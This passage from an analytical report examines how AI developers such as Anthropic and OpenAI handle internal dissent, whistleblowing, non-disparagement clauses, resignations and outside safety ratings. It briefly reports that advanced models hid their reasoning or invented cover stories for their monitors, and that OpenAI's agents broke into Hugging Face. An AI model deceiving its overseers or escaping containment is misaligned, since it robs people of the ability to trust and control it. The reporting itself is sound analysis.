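| DeepMind's ethics board | Never disclosed | Never disclosed | Never disclosed | None known |

The appointments don't fit well with the idea that a safety-focused self-image weakens oversight. If it did, we would expect companies to appoint people who already believe in them, and those people to go easy on management. Toner and McCauley both had ties to effective altruism and cared about catastrophic risk, yet they took the most drastic step open to them by voting to remove Altman. The directors who brought him back had more conventional careers in business and government. Anthropic's trust has moved away from people who share the founders' particular fears. Overseers who believe in a company's mission can be the hardest to satisfy,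 because they hold the company to it.

The evidence is stronger that trust in the leaders replaces formal powers to overrule them. Altman initially sat on the committee meant to review his own company's safety. Anthropic's founders can abolish the trust if they agree unanimously and win a shareholder vote, and they hold half the general votes on the basis of their fitness as stewards. Both arrangements work well as long as the leaders are as good as they believe they are.

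Commercial interest also explains some of this. Investors dislike surprises like the one in November 2023, and Israel was answering their worries when he promised that Anthropic would have none. Companies that don't claim to be especially cautious have weaker formal checks on management. Meta has no body like Anthropic's trust, and xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic probably have boards and trusts meant to overrule management because of their safety-focused self-image, but these bodies are weak in large part because investors and founders want to keep control.

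The conditions placed on OpenAI in 2025 show that a mission can affect a company's conduct when someone outside the company can enforce it. When enforcement comes from inside, the outcome also depends on the staff. Anthropic's employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR, and non-founders could sell up to 10% of theirs on the first day of trading. If the trust's directors dismissed a founder over safety, employees would have to decide which side was serving the mission, with far more money at stake than OpenAI's staff had in 2023.

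## Employees who disagree

Which side employees took in such a dispute would depend partly on whom the company had hired. People who join a developer for its mission often fear the technology already, so they may notice danger sooner than other engineers. But taking the job means they have also accepted the case for building it.

### Hiring for the mission

Ivan Vendrov, a former Google engineer, joined Anthropic in autumn 2022, when it had about forty employees, and stayed for less than a year in a junior role. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), he warns readers not to take his memories as a description of the company. He wrote little down at the time, and the emotional moments are the ones he remembers best and could share without breaking the spirit of his confidentiality agreements.

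A co-founder won over one job candidate by telling him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted him. A recruiter later asked the candidate whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, and added that all the co-founders had made the pledge. He couldn't tell whether the job offer depended on his answer, and he said yes.

Anthropic interviewers ask recent candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety and its stock fell to zero, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, which relays a report by Axios. One anonymous candidate wrote on Blind, a forum for employees, that they would not be happy, but nobody has verified that account. The question may select for people who would accept the loss, or for people who can guess what the interviewer wants to hear.

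The early staff's fear seems to have been genuine. The journalist Kevin Roose visited Anthropic in 2023 and described it in his notes as the most worried company he had ever covered. He read the notes out in NPR's *Machine Gods* (2026). His co-host's fiancé works at Anthropic. An employee on the tiny business team told Roose they had to make money so the researchers could "save the world".

Vendrov remembers someone saying at lunch that they had all joined because they were worried about x-risk, the risk of human extinction. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and the conversation moved on. Nobody punished the teammate, but a newcomer would have learned which answer was normal.

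Anthropic found in a study of its own workforce that the junior share of its technical hires had fallen from 27% to 9%, and that sales, finance and recruitment were growing faster than the technical teams, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there for roughly nine months, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reported. If he is right, about half the staff arrived around or after February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and they have little reason to feel that anyone broke a promise to them. But experienced hires may find it easier than new graduates to contradict a manager.

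### Losing every argument

Vendrov had doubts within weeks. He had expected to help decide how Anthropic would use AI for good, but managers had already made most of those decisions. They had chosen products such as automated customer support, which would pay for bigger models and more research. He also couldn't see how the company's method of training helpful and harmless assistants would work for much more powerful systems.

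Nobody stopped him from saying so. He found the leaders "very responsive to criticism" and his colleagues brilliant. But by December he told a friend he couldn't win any of the arguments, and he concluded he needed to work harder and find stronger evidence. When he told his manager he wasn't getting to work on the projects he believed in, the manager advised him to work longer hours so he could do those too.

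Vendrov may have lost every argument because he was wrong. He knew he was too fond of his own grand theories, so he took his defeats seriously. But he was new, and he was arguing with people who had spent years defending the company's strategy, including against their own doubts. Like the NASA engineers before the Challenger launch, he had to prove his case, and everyone could honestly say they had listened to him.

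An Anthropic employee resigned in spring 2023, before any of his equity had vested. According to NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months*, he had written in his journal that he did not feel safe at the company. The entry describes how he felt and is not evidence of a threat. He had been sleeping badly for months, and a long relationship had ended just before he joined.

Vendrov (2026) offers a more general explanation in a companion essay, *Anthropic are the Good Guys*. He thinks Anthropic will generally do whatever increases its power, as long as this doesn't make its people look like the bad guys, or at least not worse than Altman. He doesn't accuse them of faking, and writes that they make serious sacrifices to look good to themselves and to the thinkers they admire, and that many individuals there wholeheartedly pursue the good.

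If Vendrov is right, an objection should succeed when it threatens the staff's good opinion of the company and fail when it only threatens the strategy. His own experience fits this. After the company surprised its staff with a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder wrote on Slack that they weren't there to get rich and that he would rather serve rice and beans. When Vendrov objected to the choice of products, he got a good discussion and more work. But these are one man's memories of a small company in its second year, and he says he has very little idea what happens there now.

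Calvin French-Owen, an engineer at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, described a different mood. The staff grew from about 1,000 to 3,000 while he was there, and he left without a quarrel because he wanted a fresh start. *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (Shibu, 2025) quotes him calling it "a very secretive place" and reports that he found it more serious than people might expect, with staff acting on their ideas without waiting for permission. In his own blog post, he added that he had seen more work on practical risks, such as abuse and self-harm, than on theoretical ones, such as a model seeking power. He wasn't a dissenter, so his account doesn't show how OpenAI treated dissent, but it does suggest that an engineer could work there for a year without having to argue about the mission.

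### Where a concern can go

Employees need another way to raise a concern when their manager does not resolve it. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote into its Responsible Scaling Policy that staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promised to protect them from retaliation and to let them take complaints about the officer to the board.

That channel is for reporting broken rules, so an employee who thinks Anthropic followed its policy but still misjudged a model has to persuade colleagues, which Vendrov could not do. Some staff can read the unredacted risk report, which helps because they can compare the company's reasoning with what they know.

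OpenAI has an anonymous "integrity line", and it published its policy on raising concerns in 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025 that no other leading developer had published its whistleblowing policy in full. OpenAI published its policy after a scandal about its contracts, so it probably acted more out of embarrassment than because of its self-image.

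Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has made part of this compulsory. Large developers must let staff report dangers anonymously, give the person who made the report monthly updates on the company's response, and brief their directors and officers at least quarterly. They may not punish employees for warning the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, or use a contract to stop them from doing so.

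The protection is narrow in three respects:

- It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a salesperson or a contractor who stumbles on a danger can't rely on it.
- The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that it poses a specific and substantial danger linked to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
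- It doesn't cover going to a journalist.

Most public complaints by people who have left AI companies would fail the second condition. "We are moving too fast" does not describe a specific danger, and giving a safety team too few computer chips is not illegal.

Other laws fill some of the gaps. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and it also protects contractors and former staff. A British law of 1998 protects Google DeepMind's London employees if they report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a rule. When Anthropic listed its shares, its staff gained the protection US law gives public company employees who report fraud against shareholders. That might help someone who knew that a safety claim in the prospectus was false.

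Outsiders still know almost nothing about how often anyone uses these channels. From 2027, the California attorney general must publish an annual anonymized summary of the reports made under SB 53. It won't include concerns that a company settled internally.

### Two objections inside OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never received anything near that share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

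Leike resigned that month. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes short of computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team and spread its work among other groups. That August, Altman described the 20% as a commitment to safety work across the whole company. That target is much easier to meet because the company can decide what counts as safety work.

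Leike's complaint is unusually useful because it concerned a number the company had announced. Several people backed it up, and the shortage of chips is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. But every team at an AI company wants more chips, and a team that doesn't make products will tend to lose out under commercial pressure whether or not the company's managers think they are virtuous.

John Schulman, the co-founder who took over OpenAI's alignment work, gave a different account. When he left for Anthropic in August 2024, he said he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research, and that the company's leaders had been very committed to it. He may have said this out of politeness to former colleagues, but he could have left without mentioning support.

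Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, said on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in June 2024 that he had written a memo calling the company's protection against foreign spies inadequate. After a serious security incident, he shared it with some of the directors, and the company gave him a formal warning. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for leaking information. He says the document was a harmless one he had shown to outside researchers for comment. OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

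This is one former employee's account, and OpenAI disputes the most important part of it. But whatever the reason for the dismissal, a warning for writing to directors would have discouraged other staff from doing the same.

### What people could say after leaving

On 17 May 2024, the day Leike explained his resignation, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox (*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*) that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement clause, which forbade them from criticising the company or mentioning that the clause existed. Those who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned.

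Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, refused to sign. He estimated that the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he should have. Piper then published company documents from April 2023 that bore Altman's signature and gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so he may have been telling the truth. But departing staff had received letters threatening their equity, and some had only a week to decide whether to sign.

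Within days OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from the clause, unless the company had made the same promise in return, and told them they would keep their equity. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that staff had noticed the problem about a month earlier and that he was to blame for how long it had lasted. In July the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about other terms in OpenAI's agreements. They said these terms required staff to give up their right to a reward for reporting wrongdoing and to ask the company's permission before talking to regulators. OpenAI answered that its policy protected such reports.

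A few weeks later, at the end of June, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there that he was confident Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish replied within days that Anthropic had never tied such clauses to vested equity, but had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said the company now recognised that this conflicted with its mission, and he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose the clause.

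Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher who had moved to Google DeepMind, replied that his own agreement had clearly forbidden him to mention it. Anthropic had since released him from the agreement, and he thought McCandlish might not have known that it contained this ban.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Departing staff in general | Staff who took severance pay, and some employees outside the US |
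| What a refusal could cost | Vested equity | Severance pay |
| Could signers mention the clause? | No | No, in at least one case |
| Who made it public | A journalist, using leaked documents | A critic on a forum |
| What the company did | Dropped the clause and released most former staff | Began dropping it on 1 June 2024 and promised not to enforce it against safety concerns |

OpenAI's version was far harsher because it threatened pay that people had already earned, which most companies don't do. McCandlish's dates suggest that Anthropic started to correct its contracts a week or two after the news about OpenAI and a month before anyone publicly accused it. But Anthropic told the public only after the accusation. It went further in October 2024 by writing into its scaling policy that no such clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing the clause.

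Companies in many industries use clauses that restrict what former staff can say. Most likely, lawyers copied standard terms and nobody asked whether they suited a company that wanted the public to trust it with a dangerous technology. A safety-focused self-image could easily make people less likely to ask that question. Both companies gave way quickly once somebody asked it publicly, which is consistent with caring about their reputation for being good. Commercial pressure explains little, because neither company would have lost customers by letting former staff speak.

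In March 2025, Meta asked an arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting a memoir critical of the company. Meta relied on a non-disparagement term in her severance agreement, and the arbitrator ordered her to stop while the case continued. Meta makes no great claim to moral leadership, so it had less to lose than Anthropic or OpenAI by enforcing such a term. No similar enforcement has come to light at either of those companies, although a non-disparagement term can deter criticism without being enforced.

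### Why people left

| Person | Whose conduct he criticised | Company decision he named | Interests to weigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | OpenAI's | Too little computing power for his team | Joined Anthropic within two weeks |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | His own, Anthropic's and society's | None | Planned to study poetry |
| Joe Benton, August 2026 | The whole industry's | None | Moved to METR, which reviews AI companies |
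| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Anthropic's and OpenAI's | None | Gave up unvested Anthropic equity, kept equity in OpenAI |

Mrinank Sharma (not the governance analyst of the same surname) led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on internal transparency. Elliott's *AI safety boss claims 'world is in peril'*, a British radio station's report, gives his reason for leaving as "pressures to set aside what matters most", which makes his resignation letter sound more like an accusation than it was. Agarwal's *Anthropic AI engineer quits to pursue career in poetry* (2026) reports that Sharma wrote that he had seen in himself, in the organisation and in society how hard it is to let values guide actions. He also thanked his colleagues for their trust.

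He left two weeks before Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. He didn't mention the change, though as the leader of a safeguards team he may well have known it was coming. His colleague Ethan Perez called his work critical to the safety of Anthropic and other developers.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August. Two weeks later, in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that competition makes every leading developer spend too little on safety, and said that this is "not about one particular company". He thinks it was partly luck that Anthropic had no incident as bad as the Hugging Face break-in, whereas someone with a strong safety-focused self-image would have credited the company's care.

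Benton describes many of his former colleagues as terrified by what they are building. They can stop and let less conscientious people take their place, or carry on and perhaps take part in enormous harm. This is the argument for staying ahead, applied to individual employees, and it keeps people in their jobs even when they believe the danger is real. Benton chose to work on outside checks because he doubts that politicians will restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see how fast it is moving. He also wants stricter reporting of incidents and near misses, and minimum standards for safety frameworks.

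Jacob Coxon's resignation got far more attention. He wrote on 8 September that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence, and within days the post had more than 115 million views. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) correctly reported that he had spent three years at the two companies combined. Fortune ran the same report under a headline about what he had seen "in 3 years of working at the lab", as if he had spent all three at Anthropic.

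A former Anthropic employee who left after four months told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He feared that it would, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners or skip steps in the oversight process. He left two months before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised both companies.

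When describing how colleagues justified pushing ahead, he spoke of what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China". Zarkesh, who also left Anthropic that year, described the same way of thinking at much greater length. As former colleagues, they may have influenced each other, but their two accounts are still better evidence than one would be.

Leike was the only one of the four to complain about something his managers had decided. Those who left Anthropic mostly blamed the race, for which there are several possible explanations. Anthropic may treat its safety staff better, which fits Leike's decision to go there and Perez's warm words about Sharma. People who admire their leaders may also blame the situation for things they would blame on the leaders of another company. And confidentiality agreements make it much safer to criticise an industry than to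 describe a meeting. Coxon is the best evidence against the second explanation, because he knew both companies and criticised both, but four months is a short time to see whether anyone cuts corners.

### What resignations leave out

People who resign and write about it are a small and unusual group who feel strongly, can afford to leave, and enjoy or at least tolerate attention. Someone who raised a worry about a model, got the test extended by a week and went back to work won't appear in the news. A company that resolved 50 such worries and lost one researcher over the 51st would therefore look worse from outside than a company where nobody bothered to object.

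Anthropic reported "regrettable attrition" of 1% over the 12 months to September 2026 in its filing for a stock market listing and credited its culture, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s “Weird” Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses* (2026). That article is a repost from another outlet and a weak source for the figure. At a company of a few thousand people, 1% would be a few dozen departures, so the handful of public critics would be a noticeable share. But Anthropic decides which departures count as regrettable, and it hasn't said whether Sharma's, Benton's or Coxon's did.

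Money is another explanation for the low figure, since anyone with shares had a strong reason to stay until they could sell them. Palazzolo raised this question in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the morning the shares began trading. Departures over the next year will therefore be more informative than those over the last. If few people leave once they can sell, that would support the company's explanation.

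Employees who stay can't give a full account either, because they have signed confidentiality agreements, own shares and like their colleagues. Some speak up anyway. Drake Thomas, who works on pre-training at Anthropic, has called it "extremely implausible" that the leaders are conspiring to deceive their staff about the mission while really chasing profit, though he dismissed only that worry about them. His view is plausible, since leaders who hire such suspicious people would find a conspiracy hard to keep up. The leaders could still be misleading themselves, which is the problem Zarkesh described.

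Current staff have also said alarming things in public and kept their jobs. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon's post. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work and used to manage Benton, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%. Few companies would let a senior employee say that about their product. But Anthropic's chief executive also says the technology is dangerous, so an employee who agrees with him is not dissenting. A harder test of the company's tolerance for dissent would be an employee publicly calling a particular release a mistake.

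### Letters and anonymous warnings

Employees who act together are harder to dismiss as unhappy individuals. On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, since those laws protect people who report crimes and many of the risks of AI were not yet illegal. They asked companies for four promises:

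- not to ban criticism about risk, or punish it by taking away vested pay
- to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protected trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after every other channel had failed

The companies have made substantial progress on the first promise. SB 53 requires something similar to the second but does not require the independent body. The fourth is the hardest because each employee would decide when the other channels had failed, and no leading developer has publicly accepted it. A company could reasonably fear that a mistaken employee would publish its security weaknesses.

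Nanda signed the letter too, explaining that he had nothing to warn about at Google DeepMind or Anthropic, but that any company trying to build AGI should have to earn the public's trust. No current Anthropic employee signed. They may have had less to complain about or seen the letter as mainly about OpenAI. Anthropic's own use of non-disparagement clauses became public within a month.

TIME reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees, about 5% of the division, had signed a letter in May asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations and set up a body to prevent future military use. Four employees told TIME they had received no meaningful response. The staff were asking for what DeepMind's founders had obtained in 2014, with even less bargaining power than the founders had.

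In 2026 AI company employees signed another joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and this time the companies endorsed it. Pacing the frontier means limiting how fast the leading companies improve their models, and Amodei gave his September essay nearly the same title. In the 2024 letter, employees asked each company to give up some power over its own staff. A company gives up much less under a limit that applies to everyone, because its competitors slow down too, so it can agree with its employees without reversing any of its decisions. Benton points out a real obstacle to going further, since companies that agreed to restrain themselves together could be prosecuted under competition law.

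In November, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The article names none of these people, and some did not work at either company. They said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some thought researchers could fix this, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

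Several employees also told Mills that executives had become out of touch with how serious the risks were. At Anthropic in 2023, by contrast, the business team deferred to the researchers. One would expect this change if a growing company's leaders spend more time with investors, but employees also commonly say "out of touch" about executives who have listened to them and disagreed.

One idea under discussion was to keep the strongest models inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and pointed to the delay in pre-training. The reply is correct, and it also matters for governance, since a company that stopped releasing its best models would lose the scrutiny that comes with a release. But the spokesperson didn't address the employees' fear that executives would choose profit.

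OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. The company had already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two months earlier because of its results in internal tests. Somebody inside OpenAI must have reported those results to the people who shelved the model, but nobody outside the company knows whether that person had to argue for the decision.

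## How outside critics assess these developers

Outsiders can't see who argued for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, so they judge developers mostly by what the companies publish and what journalists uncover. Two non-profits use this material to grade the companies, which makes it possible to compare those founded on safety with Meta and xAI.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and how well it protects whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June, mostly from company documents and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered.

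Seven AI researchers and governance experts then graded the companies on the American scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The indicators fall into six domains, and each expert graded the domains closest to their field. They applied a fixed standard instead of ranking the companies, so in principle every company could get an A. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

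Each of the six domains counts for one sixth of the total, so a company's plan for controlling AI that is more capable than people counts as much as its openness about its products and policies. Within a domain, each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a C means that they all thought the company mediocre or that they disagreed sharply.

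| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
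| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C between December 2025 and July 2026, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 cutoff for a C+.

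### How SaferAI scores safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a research non-profit, graded twelve companies only on their written safety frameworks. They drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

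The criteria cover four dimensions, which count equally:

- Identification is how a company finds the risks.
- Analysis is how much risk it says it will accept, and which measurements would show that it had gone too far.
- Treatment covers the safeguards.
- Governance covers who decides and who checks the decision.

Anthropic's four scores, for example, average out at 34%.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
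|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
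| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The researchers deliberately set a standard that no AI company meets yet. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the difficulty of the standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company, write the framework that came third. SaferAI also supplied the indicators and much of the evidence for the safety frameworks domain of the Future of Life Institute's index, so any agreement between the two sets of grades on frameworks is weaker confirmation than it looks.

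### Do the companies founded on safety score higher?

The developers that claim to be especially cautious score higher in both studies. In the index, where one point is a full letter grade, Anthropic is 1.34 points ahead of Meta and 2.01 ahead of xAI, and OpenAI is 0.96 ahead of Meta. Google DeepMind, which makes a weaker claim to special caution, scores between OpenAI and Meta. Neither study covers Safe Superintelligence.

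With the letter grades for each domain converted back into points, Anthropic leads Meta by about two points on current harms and on information sharing and by 1.7 on governance, but by only one on risk assessment and on safety frameworks. Governance and information sharing include decisions that cost little revenue, such as whether to publish a whistleblowing policy, which only Anthropic and OpenAI among the nine developers have done. If a safety-focused self-image made a company neglect checks, the neglect should show in these decisions, but Anthropic does best there. OpenAI leads Meta on governance by only 0.7 points.

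The framework scores are less favorable. Anthropic's 13-point lead over Meta comes almost entirely from the treatment and governance scores. It was the only company to describe an executive responsible for risk in any detail, and the only one to get full marks for saying how often it would test its models. But Anthropic scored the same as xAI and lower than Meta on analysis.

Meta did better at defining unacceptable risk because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. Even xAI gave a number, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all scored 50% on whether they would halt development if their safeguards fell short. Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still had the general promise to pause. Their scale has no scores between 25%, 50% and 75%, so it may hide real differences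 between the four promises. Still, the companies founded on safety were better at saying who would check their work than at saying in advance how much risk was too much.

The gap between Anthropic and Meta has also narrowed. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, 2.67 in the December 2025 edition, and 2.66 in 2026, while Meta's score rose from 1.06 to 1.10 to 1.32. Meta published a more detailed framework as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, so regulation may have had some of the effect on Meta that a founding belief had on Anthropic.

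xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65 between the last two editions. Its grades fell furthest, by a whole letter each, in governance and information sharing, and this was the first time it didn't answer the survey. Some of the fall may therefore reflect silence more than worse conduct. But the panel had other grounds for failing xAI, including reports that people used its Grok model to make sexual images of children.

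### What the grades miss

Both studies depend heavily on what companies choose to write down. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also says its method may undervalue things that are hard to measure, such as safety culture, which is most of what a safety-focused self-image would affect.

A company can raise its score by writing more. Amazon got the best mark for protecting its models from theft, 74%, partly because it described its security over nearly three pages. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and got 0%. Amazon's security may well be better, but these scores don't show that. A company may also fail to do what it wrote. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without the document that should have contained them.

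Rankings also depend on what the critics grade. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind because Google hedged its commitments with phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The index experts, who also counted research and published tests, put Google DeepMind well ahead. The first ranking is more useful for learning what a company has promised, and the second for learning what it has done.

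Some of the index's indicators favour companies that cooperate with the institute. One records whether a company answered the survey, and another whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, co-founded the institute. The outside panel assigns the grades, which reduces the risk of bias, and its members were hard on Anthropic in their comments.

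Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the index didn't suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The company lets people download and modify its models. One of the index's indicators is whether a company stops customers from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which is very hard once anyone can download it. The objection is fair for that indicator, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no published safety framework.

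Timing caused a larger problem, because the panel's evidence ended the month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The panel praised OpenAI for the breadth of its risk testing and for using many outside testers, but a company can test widely and still fail to contain the model it is testing.

The panel raised its grade for Anthropic's safety framework from C+ to B- after the company dropped its general promise to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the retreat, and several panel members criticised it sharply. The panel may have given Anthropic credit for the risk reports and outside reviews it added at the same time, and the arrival of a new panel member may also have affected the grade. But someone who read only the grades would have thought Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

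### Critics who fear extinction

A C+ does not reassure people who think advanced AI could kill everyone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks. He told Nolan that many researchers he knows believe Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". He was reporting other people's opinions and didn't say how many researchers he meant. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

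The best argument for this view starts from the difference between relative and absolute safety. If the main danger is losing control of a self-improving system, the most important questions are which company builds one first and whether anyone can control it. A careless company two years behind may be less dangerous than a fairly careful one in the lead. Members of the index panel described both Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards recursive self-improvement, and one called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate".

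A reputation for caution could then make things worse by helping the company get to the front. It attracts researchers who would refuse to work at xAI and reassures legislators who might otherwise step in. Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that its first policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt somewhat similar standards within months. If competitors follow Anthropic when it tightens its rules, they may also follow when it loosens them. One panel member wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

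The dates don't fit that last charge well, because Google and OpenAI had both made some safeguards depend on what their competitors did about a year before Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. But Anthropic had widened its exception for careless competitors before either company made that change. Nobody has shown that Google or OpenAI copied it, and each had its own commercial reasons for wanting such a clause.

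The best reply to Adler's colleagues is that any company leading the race would be the most likely to cause a catastrophe, so their charge may reflect Anthropic's position more than its reputation. To show that the reputation adds danger, critics would need evidence that Anthropic is ahead because of it. Amodei provides some when he says many recruits joined because of a responsible practice. But if those recruits would otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Google, the reputation has only moved the danger to a company with better grades. If they would have stayed out of the industry or worked on safety elsewhere, the critics have a much stronger case.

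David Krueger, a computer scientist on the panel, called companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute. But he welcomed the chief executives' moves towards a coordinated slowdown. When the panel graded the companies in June, every offer to slow down depended on competitors stopping at the same time in several countries, including China. OpenAI and Anthropic have since held back some work on their own, though neither has stopped for long.

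### Critics concerned with present harms

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute wants AI companies to meet the standards that safety engineers already use elsewhere. She called Anthropic's old pause promise a "veneer of safety". In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), she and Sarah Myers West accused AI companies of "safety revisionism", by which they meant replacing established safety methods with vaguer ones of their own. They argued that speculation about extinction and an arms race lets these companies decide for everyone how much risk is acceptable, including in military uses.

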